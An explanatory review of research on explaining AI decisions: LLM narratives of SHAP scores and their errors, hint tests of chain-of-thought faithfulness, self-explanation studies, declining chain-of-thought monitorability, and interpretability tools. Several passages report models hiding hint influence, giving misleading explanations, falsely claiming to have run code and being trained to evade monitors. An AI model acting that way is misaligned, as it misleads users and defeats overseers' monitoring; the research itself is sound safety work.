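One way to turn feature scores into text is to fill the gaps in a template sentence. TalkToModel, one of the systems that Cedro and Martens compared, produces phrases this way, such as "is the second most important feature and has a negative influence on the prediction". A template can't get the sign of a score wrong, but the text is repetitive. Text from a language model reads more naturally but can contain mistakes and claims that don't come from the scores.

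### SHAPstories and Explingo

*Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (Martens, Hinns and colleagues, 2023) introduced SHAPstories, an early system that uses GPT-4 to write stories from SHAP scores. The prompt describes the dataset, explains SHAP, and gives the prediction, whether it was correct, and the full score table. It asks GPT-4 for a plausible, fluent story about why the model could have made this prediction. The story must cover only the features with the largest absolute scores, be at most eight sentences long, and end with a summary. Martens and colleagues note that a short text with a summary can be more persuasive, though not necessarily more accurate.

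SHAPstories has no automatic check, and one of the published examples shows why it needs one. According to the table, the applicant rents his home, but the story describes him as living in his own house. It also calls savings of less than 100 Deutsche Mark "significant".

*Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) added a grader, and uses GPT-4o as both writer and grader. From an entry such as (living area, 2,090 square feet, +16,382), the writer might produce a sentence saying that the living space raises the predicted price by about $16,400. The grader receives the scores and the text and rates the text's accuracy, completeness and fluency, while a formula based on word count rates its conciseness. Each of these four qualities is worth up to 4 points. If a text scores too low, the system can show users the ordinary chart instead.

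The grader's accuracy judgements matched human labels on 48 of 50 texts. But Zytek and colleagues had adjusted its instructions until it reached at least 95 per cent agreement on those same texts, so it may do worse on new ones. In a later test, the grader rejected a correct statement that a mushroom's lack of odour and broad gills made the model more likely to classify it as poisonous.

Users can give Explingo a few sample texts to imitate. Without samples, its texts scored a perfect 4 for accuracy but only 0.85 for conciseness. With one hand-written sample, conciseness rose to 3.75 and accuracy fell to 3.29. The grading method may explain part of this fall. One set of samples, about PDF files, used phrases such as "larger file size", which the grader couldn't verify because it had no averages to compare with. Texts in that style scored 0 for accuracy in the two settings that scored best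 overall.

### Checking a text against its table

Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, separate reading from judging. A second language model reads the text without seeing the scores. For each feature in the text, it extracts four things:

- the rank, meaning how important the feature is compared with the others;
- the sign, meaning the direction in which it pushed the output;
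- the feature's value, if the text gives one;
- any assumption that the writer added to explain the effect.

A simple program then compares the first three with the table. For each of them,

accuracy = correct statements / statements found

A text is not penalized for leaving something out, so one that gives only a single value, correctly, has a value accuracy of 1. Swapping two features counts as two rank errors.

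To test the check, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues had GPT-4o write 60 texts from tables with the scores shuffled among the features. The check flagged all 60. It also flagged 8 of 60 texts written by people, but 7 of these did contain mistakes or ambiguous wording, so it wrongly flagged only 1 of 53 correct texts. These are good results, but a shuffled table usually produces several errors at once, so the test doesn't measure how often the check would miss a single wrong sign.

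The added assumptions are harder to assess because the table contains nothing to compare them with. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tried perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model. When they rewrote 47 assumptions by hand to make them unreasonable, perplexity rose for 42. But perplexity failed on assumptions that language models wrote to justify false scores, probably because the models gave plausible-sounding reasons. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) also found perplexity uninformative and dropped it.

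He and Martens use the check to correct texts as well as to judge them. A language model writes a text, the checker lists the errors, and the model rewrites it. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as both writer and checker, the number of texts with errors fell from 30 out of 100 to 6, and then to 3. But the same checker guided the revisions and counted the remaining errors, so any errors it couldn't detect would have gone uncorrected and uncounted. He and Martens also had five language models extract the information and vote, which improved the results for four of the five writers.

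Adding another reviewer to make the text more coherent lowered rank accuracy on four of the five datasets. This reviewer could recommend moving sentences, and the checker usually infers a feature's rank from its position in the text. The reviewer also found errors that the checker can't detect. In one text, "However" joined two factors that both lowered a student's chances of passing, which would be wrong even if all the ranks, signs and values were right.

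### Scores that the writer finds implausible

Language models make more mistakes when the scores are counterintuitive. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues reversed the signs in their tables, so that, for example, scoring goals lowered a football team's chances of winning an award. The language models restored the original sign for 15 to 31 per cent of features, depending on the model, compared with about 4 per cent expected from their usual error rate. In the student data, they most often restored the sign for past failures, where the reversed claim was especially hard to justify.

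Real scores can also be surprising. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) tested five writers on 400 people with unfavourable predictions about credit, employment or education. Each text had to explain the three features with the largest scores.

| Writer model | Values correct | Signs correct | Ranks correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
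| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

In 86 per cent of the sign errors, the writer presented a favourable feature as a reason for the unfavourable decision. Van den Bulck and colleagues call these errors plausible falsehoods. In data on Saudi employees, having one to five years of experience always counted in the employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases, on the grounds that longer experience goes with stability and commitment. More women than men had this much experience, so the sign of the most important feature was correct in the texts for only 37 per cent of women, compared with 70 per cent of men.

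Sometimes the top three features all pointed away from the decision that the writer had to explain. Two of the models then invented problems, for example by telling students who had never failed a class that they had "faced challenges in the past". Three features may not be enough to explain an unfavourable output, so a writer told to explain it has to find a reason elsewhere.

Such errors are easy to miss when a model behaves as people expect. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) compares an ordinary language model with FAX, which verifies each claim in a draft. On a faithfulness scale where a random explanation scores 0.5, the ordinary model scored 0.74 and FAX scored 0.70. The researchers then removed the feature that best matched the language model's expectations and retrained the models being explained. The ordinary model's score fell to 0.60, while FAX scored 0.71. Some of the ordinary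 model's apparent faithfulness probably came from good guesses.

### Measuring how narrative a text is

Cedro and Martens ask a different question, namely whether a text is a narrative or just a list in sentences. They look for four properties: continuous structure, cause-effect mechanisms, linguistic fluency and lexical diversity. They measure these with seven metrics, where P is the perplexity of the text:

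| Property | Metric | Formula | More narrative if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous structure | Continuous Structure Rate | (P shuffled − P ordered) / P ordered | higher |
| Continuous structure | Diversity-adjusted Context Progression Rate | r / (share of distinct word pairs)² | lower |
| Continuous structure | Connectives-adjusted Context Progression Rate | r / (share of connectives)² | lower |
| Cause and effect | Cause-Effect-adjusted Context Progression Rate | r / (share of cause-effect phrases)² | lower |
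| Fluency | Fluency-Diversity Rate | (share of distinct word pairs)² / ln P | higher |
| Lexical diversity | Type-Token-adjusted Context Progression Rate | r / (share of distinct words)² | lower |
| Lexical diversity | Verb-adjusted Context Progression Rate | r / (share of verbs)² | lower |

Cedro and Martens measure the perplexity of the first sentence, then of the first two, and so on, and fit the curve *A·rˣ + C* to the results. The number *r* describes how quickly perplexity levels off as the text goes on. A smaller *r* means each new sentence quickly becomes easier to predict from the earlier ones.

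The Continuous Structure Rate measures how much harder a text is to predict when its sentences are shuffled. For the credit narrative about the 22-year-old applicant, perplexity rose from 15.10 to 22.89, a rate of (22.89 − 15.10) / 15.10 = 0.52. For the plain description, it rose from 4.65 to 6.49, a rate of 0.40. Even a list depends somewhat on its order, since "the second most important feature" normally follows the first.

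Cedro and Martens compared seven ways of writing explanations, using 30 cases from each of six datasets on reoffending, diabetes, football, German credit, stroke and student performance. A version of SHAPstories and a variant with extra narrative rules had the best average ranks, while TalkToModel and the original Explingo had the worst.

This ranking is less informative than it seems, because those two systems write single sentences. Six of the seven metrics need several sentences, so Cedro and Martens placed both systems joint last on all six. Every statistically significant difference between two systems on those metrics involves one of the single-sentence systems. With only six datasets, the test could easily have missed other differences. However, the Continuous Structure Rate scores don't consistently favour stories over multi-sentence templates either. On the reoffending data, the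 SHAPstories version scored 0.13 and the template 0.15. On the stroke data, they scored 0.22 and 0.24.

The remaining metric, the Fluency-Diversity Rate, separates some multi-sentence systems. But Cedro and Martens wrote a meaningless text, with sentences such as "Thus, the model works, and the final decision stands", to show that older measures are easy to fool. Putting their figures for this text into the Fluency-Diversity Rate formula gives 0.94² / ln 17.37 = 0.31, the same as for the credit narrative.

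The metrics are also computed without the score table, so a text can rate as highly narrative and still be wrong. For the 22-year-old, the SHAPstories version reversed the direction of two feature scores. It suggested that the large credit amount might signal confidence in repayment, and that her age was a possible concern that other factors outweighed.

### Added order

Feature scores add up to the same total in any order, but a writer has to describe one of them first. Starting with the largest is harmless, because the scores support that ranking. The text becomes misleading if it presents the order of description as a sequence of events inside the model.

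Model A starts from an output of 0.2. A narrative might say that the applicant's steady income first raised the output to 0.6 and her low debt then raised it to 0.9. The ranks, signs and total are correct, but with steady income alone Model A outputs 0.4, not 0.6. The same narrative would be a fair account of Model B, which has identical scores, so the writer can't tell from the scores whether it is true.

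The Continuous Structure Rate rewards dependence on order without asking where the order comes from. A phrase such as "building on that shift" ties a sentence to the one before it, which should make shuffling more disruptive. It also suggests that one feature's effect depended on another's, which ordinary scores can't establish. Different links need different evidence:

| Link in the text | Evidence that would support it |
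|---|---|
| "the most important factor" | the ranking in the table |
| "outweighs the credit amount" | adding up the scores |
| "first", "then" | a model that really works in that order, such as a single tree |
| "especially because she also rents" | an interaction score, or running the model on changed inputs |
| "because young people have short credit histories" | evidence about borrowers, and about what the model learned from them |

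### Added reasons

The last kind of link comes from the writer's general knowledge. The prompt for the SHAPstories version that Cedro and Martens tested includes the instruction: "Try to introduce external knowledge that you might have." In an example from *Enhancing the Interpretability of SHAP Values Using Large Language Models* (Zeng and Zhu, 2024), a model predicts that a Titanic passenger survived, mainly because she was a woman travelling first class. The text adds that first class historically had a higher survival rate. That is true and probably explains why the model learned the pattern, but the information isn't in the scores.

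Other additions have less support. With the extra narrative rules, the text about the 22-year-old ends by suggesting that young renters are increasingly reliable borrowers, a trend that nothing in the table shows. Van den Bulck and colleagues found a clearer error in texts about students. Their prompt stated that the model had not used the students' health, but GPT-4o mini mentioned poor health in 28 per cent of the texts about students who had it, and nearly half of these mentions included a claim that it affected the outcome.

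When space is limited, adding even a true statement can leave less room for the features behind a decision. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often wrote in its explanations to rejected law school applicants that their race and gender had played no role. This disclaimer appeared for 38 per cent of non-white applicants and 12 per cent of white ones. Under a 250-word limit, texts with the disclaimer mentioned 11 per cent of the features outside the top three, compared with 24 per cent for texts without it.

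The case for adding reasons is that a bare list of feature scores can be confusing. An applicant who reads that being 22 lowered her risk will wonder why, and if the text doesn't offer a reason, she may invent one. Five of the data scientists who read SHAPstories objected to such additions, and one called this "postulating beyond the facts". Martens and colleagues reply that people also make assumptions when they turn an explanation into a story.

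An added reason can also be a useful hypothesis. Martens and colleagues describe an image classifier that labeled a lighthouse as a missile, but changed the label when they blurred a cloud. GPT-4 suggested that the cloud looked like a missile's trail. The blurring shows that the cloud affected the label, but GPT-4's explanation of why is a guess, which a developer could test by changing the cloud's shape.

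Both sides could accept a text that marks its assumptions. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues already extract each assumption as a separate sentence, so a system could print them under a heading such as "possible reasons, not taken from the model". Even with these labels, the sign of each score would still need checking, because GPT-4o mini's assumption about experience and commitment reversed a correct score.

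### What the text inherits from the scores

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues state that they treat the SHAP table as correct. Under that assumption, a text faithful to the table is also faithful to the model. Without it, a perfect result shows only that the writer copied the table accurately, including any errors in it.

Rewriting can also hide the choices behind the scores. One of the texts from Van den Bulck and colleagues compares an applicant's 48-month loan with an average of about 18 months among approved applicants. Readers will probably assume the score for loan length measures this difference, but it does so only if the baseline also consisted of approved applicants. Developers often use a sample of all applicants instead. In Cedro and Martens's comparison, the SHAPstories version leaves out the scores, as its prompt requires, so readers can't tell how much of the output the text leaves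 unexplained.

A text can report feature scores accurately and still mislead. The two decision trees described earlier follow the same rule, but their branch averages rank income and debt in opposite orders. A careful writer would therefore name income as the main reason in one text and low debt in the other, and both texts would score perfectly on rank, sign and value.

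## How far can a language model's explanation of its own answer be trusted?

A reader can check text written from a table of feature scores against the table. A language model's explanation of its own answer comes with no such table, and the explanation would be just as fluent if the model had no information about what caused the answer. The reader can therefore test it only by changing the input and seeing whether the answer changes as the explanation implies.

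### Before the answer or after it

A chain of thought can be part of the computation that produces an answer, while an explanation written afterwards can at best describe that computation. Suppose a model has to multiply 47 by 36 and writes that 47 × 30 is 1,410 and 47 × 6 is 282. When it reaches the total, both numbers are already in its input and it only has to add them. Without the written steps, the network would have to do all the work internally, with a fixed number of layers for each token. A long enough calculation doesn't fit in those layers, so the model has to write out some of the intermediate results.

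*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper by researchers from OpenAI, Redwood Research and elsewhere, argues that models that reason in human language offer "a unique opportunity for AI safety". A person or another model can read the reasoning and look for an intent to misbehave. The paper also warns that this opportunity may be fragile.

Reasoning written before an answer may not have affected it. A model may write out steps for an easy question that it could have answered without them. Even if the steps did affect the answer, something the model didn't mention may have affected it too. Hint tests check for such unmentioned causes.

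### Hint tests

In a hint test, a tester asks a model the same question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer. If the hint changes the answer, the tester checks whether the chain of thought mentions the hint's influence.

Miles Turpin and colleagues made the problem widely known in 2023 with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Hase and Potts's *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) summarises the finding: models interpreted the evidence in a prompt selectively to reach conclusions that seemed settled in advance. By 2025, developers were training reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering, and several groups ran hint tests on them. Yanda Chen and colleagues stated their finding in the title of their paper, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*.

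Hase and Potts used hints such as a fake answer key or a remark that a Stanford professor favours one option. On two-option questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, one set of six hints changed 35 per cent of the answers from the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, and another set changed 16 per cent. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught only 12 per cent of the answers that a hint had changed.

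In one example from Hase and Potts, a woman asks whether it was wrong to eat the last doughnut, which her husband had been saving. The prompt ends with the user's opinion that the answer is no, which changes the model's answer from yes to no. The reasoning given is that taking the doughnut was minor and perhaps rude, but not morally unacceptable. The printed reasoning mentions the user's opinion, although Hase and Potts write that it doesn't, but nothing in it indicates that the opinion decided the answer. A monitor that only searched for a mention of the opinion would have accepted this explanation.

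Hint tests provide unusually good evidence that an explanation has left out a cause, because the tester adds the hint, such as a professor's opinion, and can remove it. They don't show how often explanations leave out causes in ordinary use. An explanation that mentions the hint may also be wrong about everything else that influenced the answer. As models become harder to mislead, hints change fewer answers, which leaves fewer cases to test. Mayne and colleagues quote Anthropic's acknowledgement, in its report on the 2025 model Claude Sonnet 4.5, that it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

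### Eighteen models and 7,000 counterfactuals

Mayne and colleagues' simulatability test, which doesn't rely on hints, used 1,000 pairs of similar cases from each of seven datasets. Six contained records on heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, income, bank marketing and employees who might leave their jobs. The seventh, Moral Machines, contained dilemmas in which a self-driving car can't avoid killing someone. A template turned each case into a short description, such as one of a male patient in his forties with normal cholesterol.

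The 18 models came from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Five models acted as predictors. Depending on which model they were predicting, they got 64 to 75 per cent of the answers right without explanations and 70 to 82 per cent with them. The normalised gain, which is the share of the predictors' errors that the explanations removed, ranged from 11 to 37 per cent across the 18 models.

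The gain varied widely around the average. It was 43 per cent on the diabetes records but only 6 per cent on the moral dilemmas, where explanations from the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 made predictions worse, with a gain of −30 per cent. In the Qwen 3 family, the gain rose steadily with model size, from 11 per cent for the smallest model to 36 per cent for the largest, but the commercial models showed no clear trend. More reasoning before the answer made little difference. The conclusions were the same when the predictors read the chain of thought instead of the explanation meant for users.

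Some of the gain comes from correcting the predictors' tendency to expect a different answer too often when they had no explanation. When the first model had kept its answer, Gemma 3 27B wrongly predicted a change 30 per cent of the time without an explanation and 15 per cent of the time with one. An explanation could produce that improvement by making the original answer sound firm, without identifying the right factors. Mayne and colleagues report that their conclusions hold with alternative baselines, which suggests that this effect does not account for the whole gain.

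Better predictors also benefited less. The two strongest gained about 5 percentage points and the other three 11 to 12. The strongest two had less room to improve, but they also gained a smaller share of the possible improvement, about 23 per cent compared with 33 to 36 per cent for the others. All five are well behind today's best models, so a current model might benefit less from the same explanations.

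### Explanations that mislead everyone

Mayne and colleagues list figures for several models, and about 6 to 15 per cent of each model's explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors were wrong after reading them. The smallest open models had the highest rates, but even the larger commercial models had rates of 6 to 8 per cent.

The clearest case was GPT-5.2's answer to one of the moral dilemmas. A car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. The model chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal, so it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. The researchers then swapped the sexes. Under the stated principle, the car should still continue, this time killing the women, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve and kill the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same on this question.

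The principle can't explain both choices, but a preference for sparing women would. One pair of answers doesn't establish that preference, since the model might choose differently on another run. The pair does show why the explanation is dangerous, because a reader given a general rule in neutral terms would have no reason to ask whether sex affected the choices.

Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mainly had trouble putting into words how they used the features relevant to the task. The evidence from the other datasets mostly doesn't suggest that the models were hiding biases they were trained not to admit. In the income data, changing a person's sex, race or age didn't make a highly misleading explanation more likely, but changing their education or occupation did. In the breast cancer data, such explanations were 1.83 times as common when the counterfactual changed whether the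 patient had received radiation therapy. Changing the degree of malignancy, which affected the answers most, made no difference. None of these tasks gave the models an incentive to mislead, so the study leaves open how faithful explanations would be from a model that had one.

### Does a model know something special about itself?

An explanation might help predictors simply because it is sensible. Any competent account of why a patient probably has heart disease mentions the risk factors that most models use. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model that had given the same answer but belonged to a different family. The table shows the normalised gains for the top three models in each family.

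| Family | Model's own explanation | Another model's explanation | Advantage, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

(The advantages come from unrounded figures.)

Models' own explanations did better than those from other models in every family, even when the other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues infer that models have privileged self-knowledge, meaning information about themselves that an outside observer can't get. One possible source is the chain of thought, which a model can use when it explains itself. But the Gemma 3 models don't write one and still had an advantage, though it was the smallest of the five.

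The advantage is real but small. Explanations from a model unrelated to the one being predicted gave between 88 and 95 per cent of the gain, so most of what these explanations contribute doesn't require self-knowledge.

The comparison also doesn't test what an outsider could learn by studying the model's answers. The replacement explanations came from other models, which were explaining their own answers and hadn't seen how the first model answered other cases. An observer who had studied a few hundred of the first model's answers might explain it as well as it explains itself, or better. So the experiment doesn't support the claim that self-explanations contain information "not derivable from a model's input-output behavior."

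A model can also describe itself well without examining its own computation. Suppose training has led a model to treat chest pain as more important than cholesterol. This tendency will affect its diagnoses and also make it bring up chest pain whenever it writes about heart disease. Its explanations would then match its answers better than another model's explanations of those answers would, because the same tendency shapes both.

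Researchers disagree about whether a model could do more than this. Herrewijnen and colleagues hold that a model explaining its own answer has no access to how the answer came about. However, a language model uses its activations at earlier tokens to produce later ones, so traces of the original computation are available to it. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) tries to use these traces by adding a separate role, called the observer, to Qwen3.6-27B. The observer uses the same network as the assistant that talks to users, but training rewards it only for answering questions about the assistant correctly. The researchers checked those answers against the assistant's behaviour.

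In one example, the assistant falsely claimed to have run code and repeated the claim when the user asked. The observer reported that the code had never run. The researchers tested the observer on five kinds of problem, including flattery and cheating on coding tasks. They scored each method by how well it separated bad behaviour from good, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Average score |
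|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| A more capable outside model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| Asking the assistant directly | 0.776 |
| Two larger outside models trained on the observer's data | 0.684 and 0.647 |

The last row is the paper's evidence for privileged access, since those models received the same training but have a different network. But they did worse than an outside model without that training, so they are a weak comparison. The advantage over that outside model is about 0.08. When each method reasons before giving its verdict, the advantage disappears, and the observer only roughly matches an outside model reading the transcript. The 0.776 result matters most for ordinary users, because they can only ask the assistant directly.

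### Training models to explain themselves

Ordinary training rewards a model for being correct about the world but rarely for being correct about itself. Several groups have tried to add a reward for accurate self-description.

Hase and Potts call their method Counterfactual Simulation Training. With hints, it works like this:

1. The model answers a question with a hint, writing out its reasoning, and then answers the same question without the hint.
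2. A second model, the simulator, reads the reasoning from the hinted version and predicts the answer to the other one.
3. If the prediction is wrong, the model rewrites its reasoning to state the hint's influence, with up to ten attempts to get the simulator's prediction right.
4. Training makes the successful reasoning more likely and the misleading reasoning less likely.

The process repeats for up to six rounds. It discourages the model from concealing that it followed a hint, but not from following one. After training, the model follows hints as readily as before, but a reader can now tell from its reasoning. In the doughnut example, it first argues that eating the doughnut was wrong, then adds "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and answers no.

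To measure the effect, Hase and Potts combine two rates:

G-mean = √(share of hint-driven answers the monitor catches × share of other answers it correctly clears)

A monitor scores 0 if it always raises the alarm or never does. Training raised this score by about 35 points. On the sentence questions, the monitor caught 87 per cent of hint-driven answers after training, up from 12 per cent, with false alarms below 3 per cent. Instructions alone achieved much less than training, even when the prompt described the test to the model.

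Training improved the simulator's accuracy by only about 2 points on more general counterfactuals. These were related questions, such as one that asked for the least of something instead of the most, or about a mixture of gases instead of minerals. On two of the four datasets, even that gain came from the model's answers becoming more predictable, not from better reasoning.

The two figures aren't on the same scale, since one is a G-mean and the other plain accuracy. The general questions were also harder, because Hase and Potts kept only those on which the model and the simulator gave different answers. But other results also suggest that the training taught a narrow skill. Training on hints did not improve models' explanations on general questions, nor did training on general questions improve their explanations on hints. Training on hints did make models more likely to disclose the influence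 of kinds of hint that were absent from training, as long as the hint favoured an answer. It raised the score from 34 to 72 for such hints, but only from 53 to 57 for hints against an answer, such as a comment marking an option as incorrect.

Training a model to report when it has flattered a user doesn't teach it to explain a diagnosis faithfully. A developer who wants that would have to train the model on diagnoses, and would still need to test for influences that the training left out.

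Feature scores can also supply the training signal. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, began with short texts such as "I hate waking up early", which a model had labelled negative. They replaced one word at a time with a marker and measured how far the model's probability for "negative" fell:

importance of a word = p(label | full text) − p(label | text with that word masked)

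The word with the largest drop, here "hate", became the right answer to the question of which word mattered most. Two 2023 models, Tulu-2 7B and 13B, trained on 50,000 such examples at a time. An explanation passed the test if masking the word it named changed the model's label.

For the 13B model, the pass rate on tweets rose from 14 to 26 per cent. Even the target explanations passed only about 30 per cent of the time, because masking one word didn't change the label in most of the texts. When the task was instead to change one word so that the label would flip, such as "hate" to "love", success rose from 30 to 60 per cent. Results on other data were mixed, and the 13B model got slightly worse at these edits on the sentence questions. Models trained in one style of explanation also improved in others, so they weren't just memorising a format.

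Training a language model to report its feature scores in words combines two units of explanation that are otherwise alternatives. The scores provide evidence about the model, and the trained model can report that evidence in reply to a question, without a separate run for every word. But its explanations have the same limits as the scores. If either "superb" or "moving" is enough to give a review a positive label, both words would score close to zero, because removing one leaves the other, and the method might teach the model to name some third word.

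A model rewarded for explanations that satisfy a particular monitor may learn to write whatever that monitor accepts. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) use no monitor in training and instead reward a chain of thought for reducing a reader's uncertainty about the model's output. They tested this on three models that had been deliberately trained to make their reasoning harder to monitor, and monitoring improved in all three. But the reward depends only on how well the chain of thought predicts the output, and a chain of thought that predicts an answer can still give the wrong reason for it.

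### When models write less down

All this work relies on models writing down informative reasoning. Models usually needed to do this to solve hard problems, but that is changing. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report on tests of new models at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. They found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than expected.

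One of these properties is a model's need to write down its reasoning. According to a Chinese news report on the tests, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers a wider range of tasks and a longer period. It estimates that GPT-5.5 could answer, without written reasoning, half of the questions that take people about three minutes, and that the length of question models could handle this way had doubled roughly every year since 2019.

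OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models that were better at predicting text before any further training could also do more without writing out their reasoning. Some changes to network design also increased this ability. Other parts of training, including reinforcement learning, can increase a model's control over the contents of its chain of thought. OpenAI's researchers consider both abilities imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but they expect monitoring through the chain of thought to get harder as models improve. If they are right, developers can't avoid this just by declining to train models to hide things, because it is a side effect of making models more capable.

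How far a chain of thought can be trusted as an explanation depends on the model and the task. When a problem is too long for the model to solve without writing out steps, those steps must be part of the computation. For shorter problems, the steps may be unnecessary, in which case they deserve little more trust than an explanation written after the answer. A tester can check whether the model needs the steps by making it answer without them. If it fails, it needed them, but if it succeeds, it may still have used them even though it didn't need to.

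Even the steps a model must write to reach its answer can become less informative when it can do more of the work without writing it down. A model that has to write 1,410 and 282 before it can multiply 47 by 36 shows how it split the problem. One that can multiply without writing these numbers may write only 1,692 and go on to the next stage of a longer calculation. Deleting or changing that line would still affect the final answer. But each written step now covers more hidden work, and a mistake or an unwanted influence can occur within a step without appearing in the text.

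## Can a model's internal state be described in plain language?

When a language model works something out without writing it down, the intermediate results still pass through its activations. Anyone with access to the network can record these activations, but a single one in a large model contains thousands of numbers, and nothing in it indicates what they mean.

### Splitting an activation into labelled parts

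One common approach uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a few directions at a time. A direction is a pattern of numbers that can be present in an activation more or less strongly. The SAE learns a large dictionary of directions, *d₁* to *dₙ*, and approximates an activation *h* as

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

where nearly all of the strengths *f* are zero. Training reduces the error in the rebuilt activation and penalises the SAE for using many directions at once.

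Suppose an activation has two numbers, (0.9, 1.2), and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE could rebuild the activation exactly from (1, 0) and (0, 1), with strengths of 0.9 and 1.2, or from (0.6, 0.8) alone, with a strength of 1.5. The penalty favours the single direction. The dictionary deliberately has more directions than the activation has numbers because, according to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, so the concepts overlap.

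Training doesn't reward directions for meaning anything to people, so they have to be labeled afterwards. A person or a language model reads the passages in which a direction is strongest and names what they have in common. A person or a model then tests how well the label predicts where the direction is active in other text. Since an SAE can have millions of directions, *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* presents an open-source program that uses language models to write and evaluate the labels.

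A label can pass this check and still be wrong. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, imagine an internal state that is active whenever a prompt mentions Dallas, Houston or El Paso. It might represent Texas, just those three cities, or large cities in the southern United States. Passages about Atlanta or rural Texas would help distinguish these possibilities, but only if the checker thinks to include them.

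Some researchers now doubt that a learned dictionary is necessary. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata proposes as a working hypothesis that a network's own neurons are understandable. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image network, were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 per cent were after later improvements to the design, with the same size and training data. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons in open-weight language models detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using neurons would remove the need to train an SAE, but somebody would still have to label them, and the labels could be wrong in the same way as labels for SAE features.

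### Replacing Texas with California

A stronger check on a label is to change the internal state and see whether the output changes as the label implies. Researchers at Anthropic did this in 2025 with Claude Haiku 3.5, in an experiment that Šekrst and Geld use as their standard of comparison. They asked the model to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A feature labelled "Texas" became active before the model answered "Austin". If the model was using this feature to find the capital, replacing it with a feature for another state should produce that state's capital. When the researchers suppressed "Texas" and put in "California", the model answered "Sacramento".

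The result is good evidence because the label could have failed this test. The features belonged to a second network, which the researchers had trained to imitate the original in a more readable form. This complicates the result, but the answer "Sacramento" came from the original model, and a poor imitation would tend to predict changes that don't happen in the original. The bigger drawback is that tracing the features behind a single prompt takes a lot of human effort, and a commercial model answers billions of prompts.

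### Asking questions about an activation

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Training it requires activations whose contents are known. For example, researchers might instruct a model to bring up quantum mechanics, record an activation from the conversation, and train the oracle to say what the model will talk about. They can then ask the oracle new questions, such as whether the model is aware that it is being evaluated.

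Oracles give direct answers in ordinary language, but the question can influence the answer. If an oracle is asked whether a model inferred that the user spoke Russian, it may give a plausible guess based on the question rather than the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained some oracles and found that simple rewording could shift their scores by about 10 per cent in either direction. When asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, one oracle produced a made-up, unrelated explanation about memorable brand names. The researchers used a single, narrow training set, so better-trained oracles may be more reliable, though they would still answer only the questions that someone thought to ask.

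### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) needs neither questions nor known answers. It consists of the two copies of a language model mentioned earlier, a verbaliser that turns an activation into text and a reconstructor that turns the text back into an activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who developed the method at Anthropic, train them as follows:

1. They run ordinary text through the model under study and record the activation *h* at one token and one layer, usually about two thirds of the way through the network.
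2. The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt with a placeholder token. The activation takes the place of the numbers that would normally represent that token, and the verbaliser writes four or five short passages about it.
3. The reconstructor, a copy of the model cut off after the chosen layer, reads only those passages and produces its own version of the activation, *ĥ*.
4. The verbaliser's reward is −‖h − ĥ‖², so it is highest when the two activations are identical.
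5. Reinforcement learning makes the verbaliser more likely to write descriptions that earn high rewards, while ordinary regression improves the reconstructor.

These steps alone don't produce readable text. A fresh copy of the model outputs nonsense when given a later layer's activation as an input token, because it has never received one before. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with supervised training. They asked Claude Opus 4.5 to read passages and list the features that a language model would probably use to predict the next words. The verbaliser learned to write these lists from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the lists.

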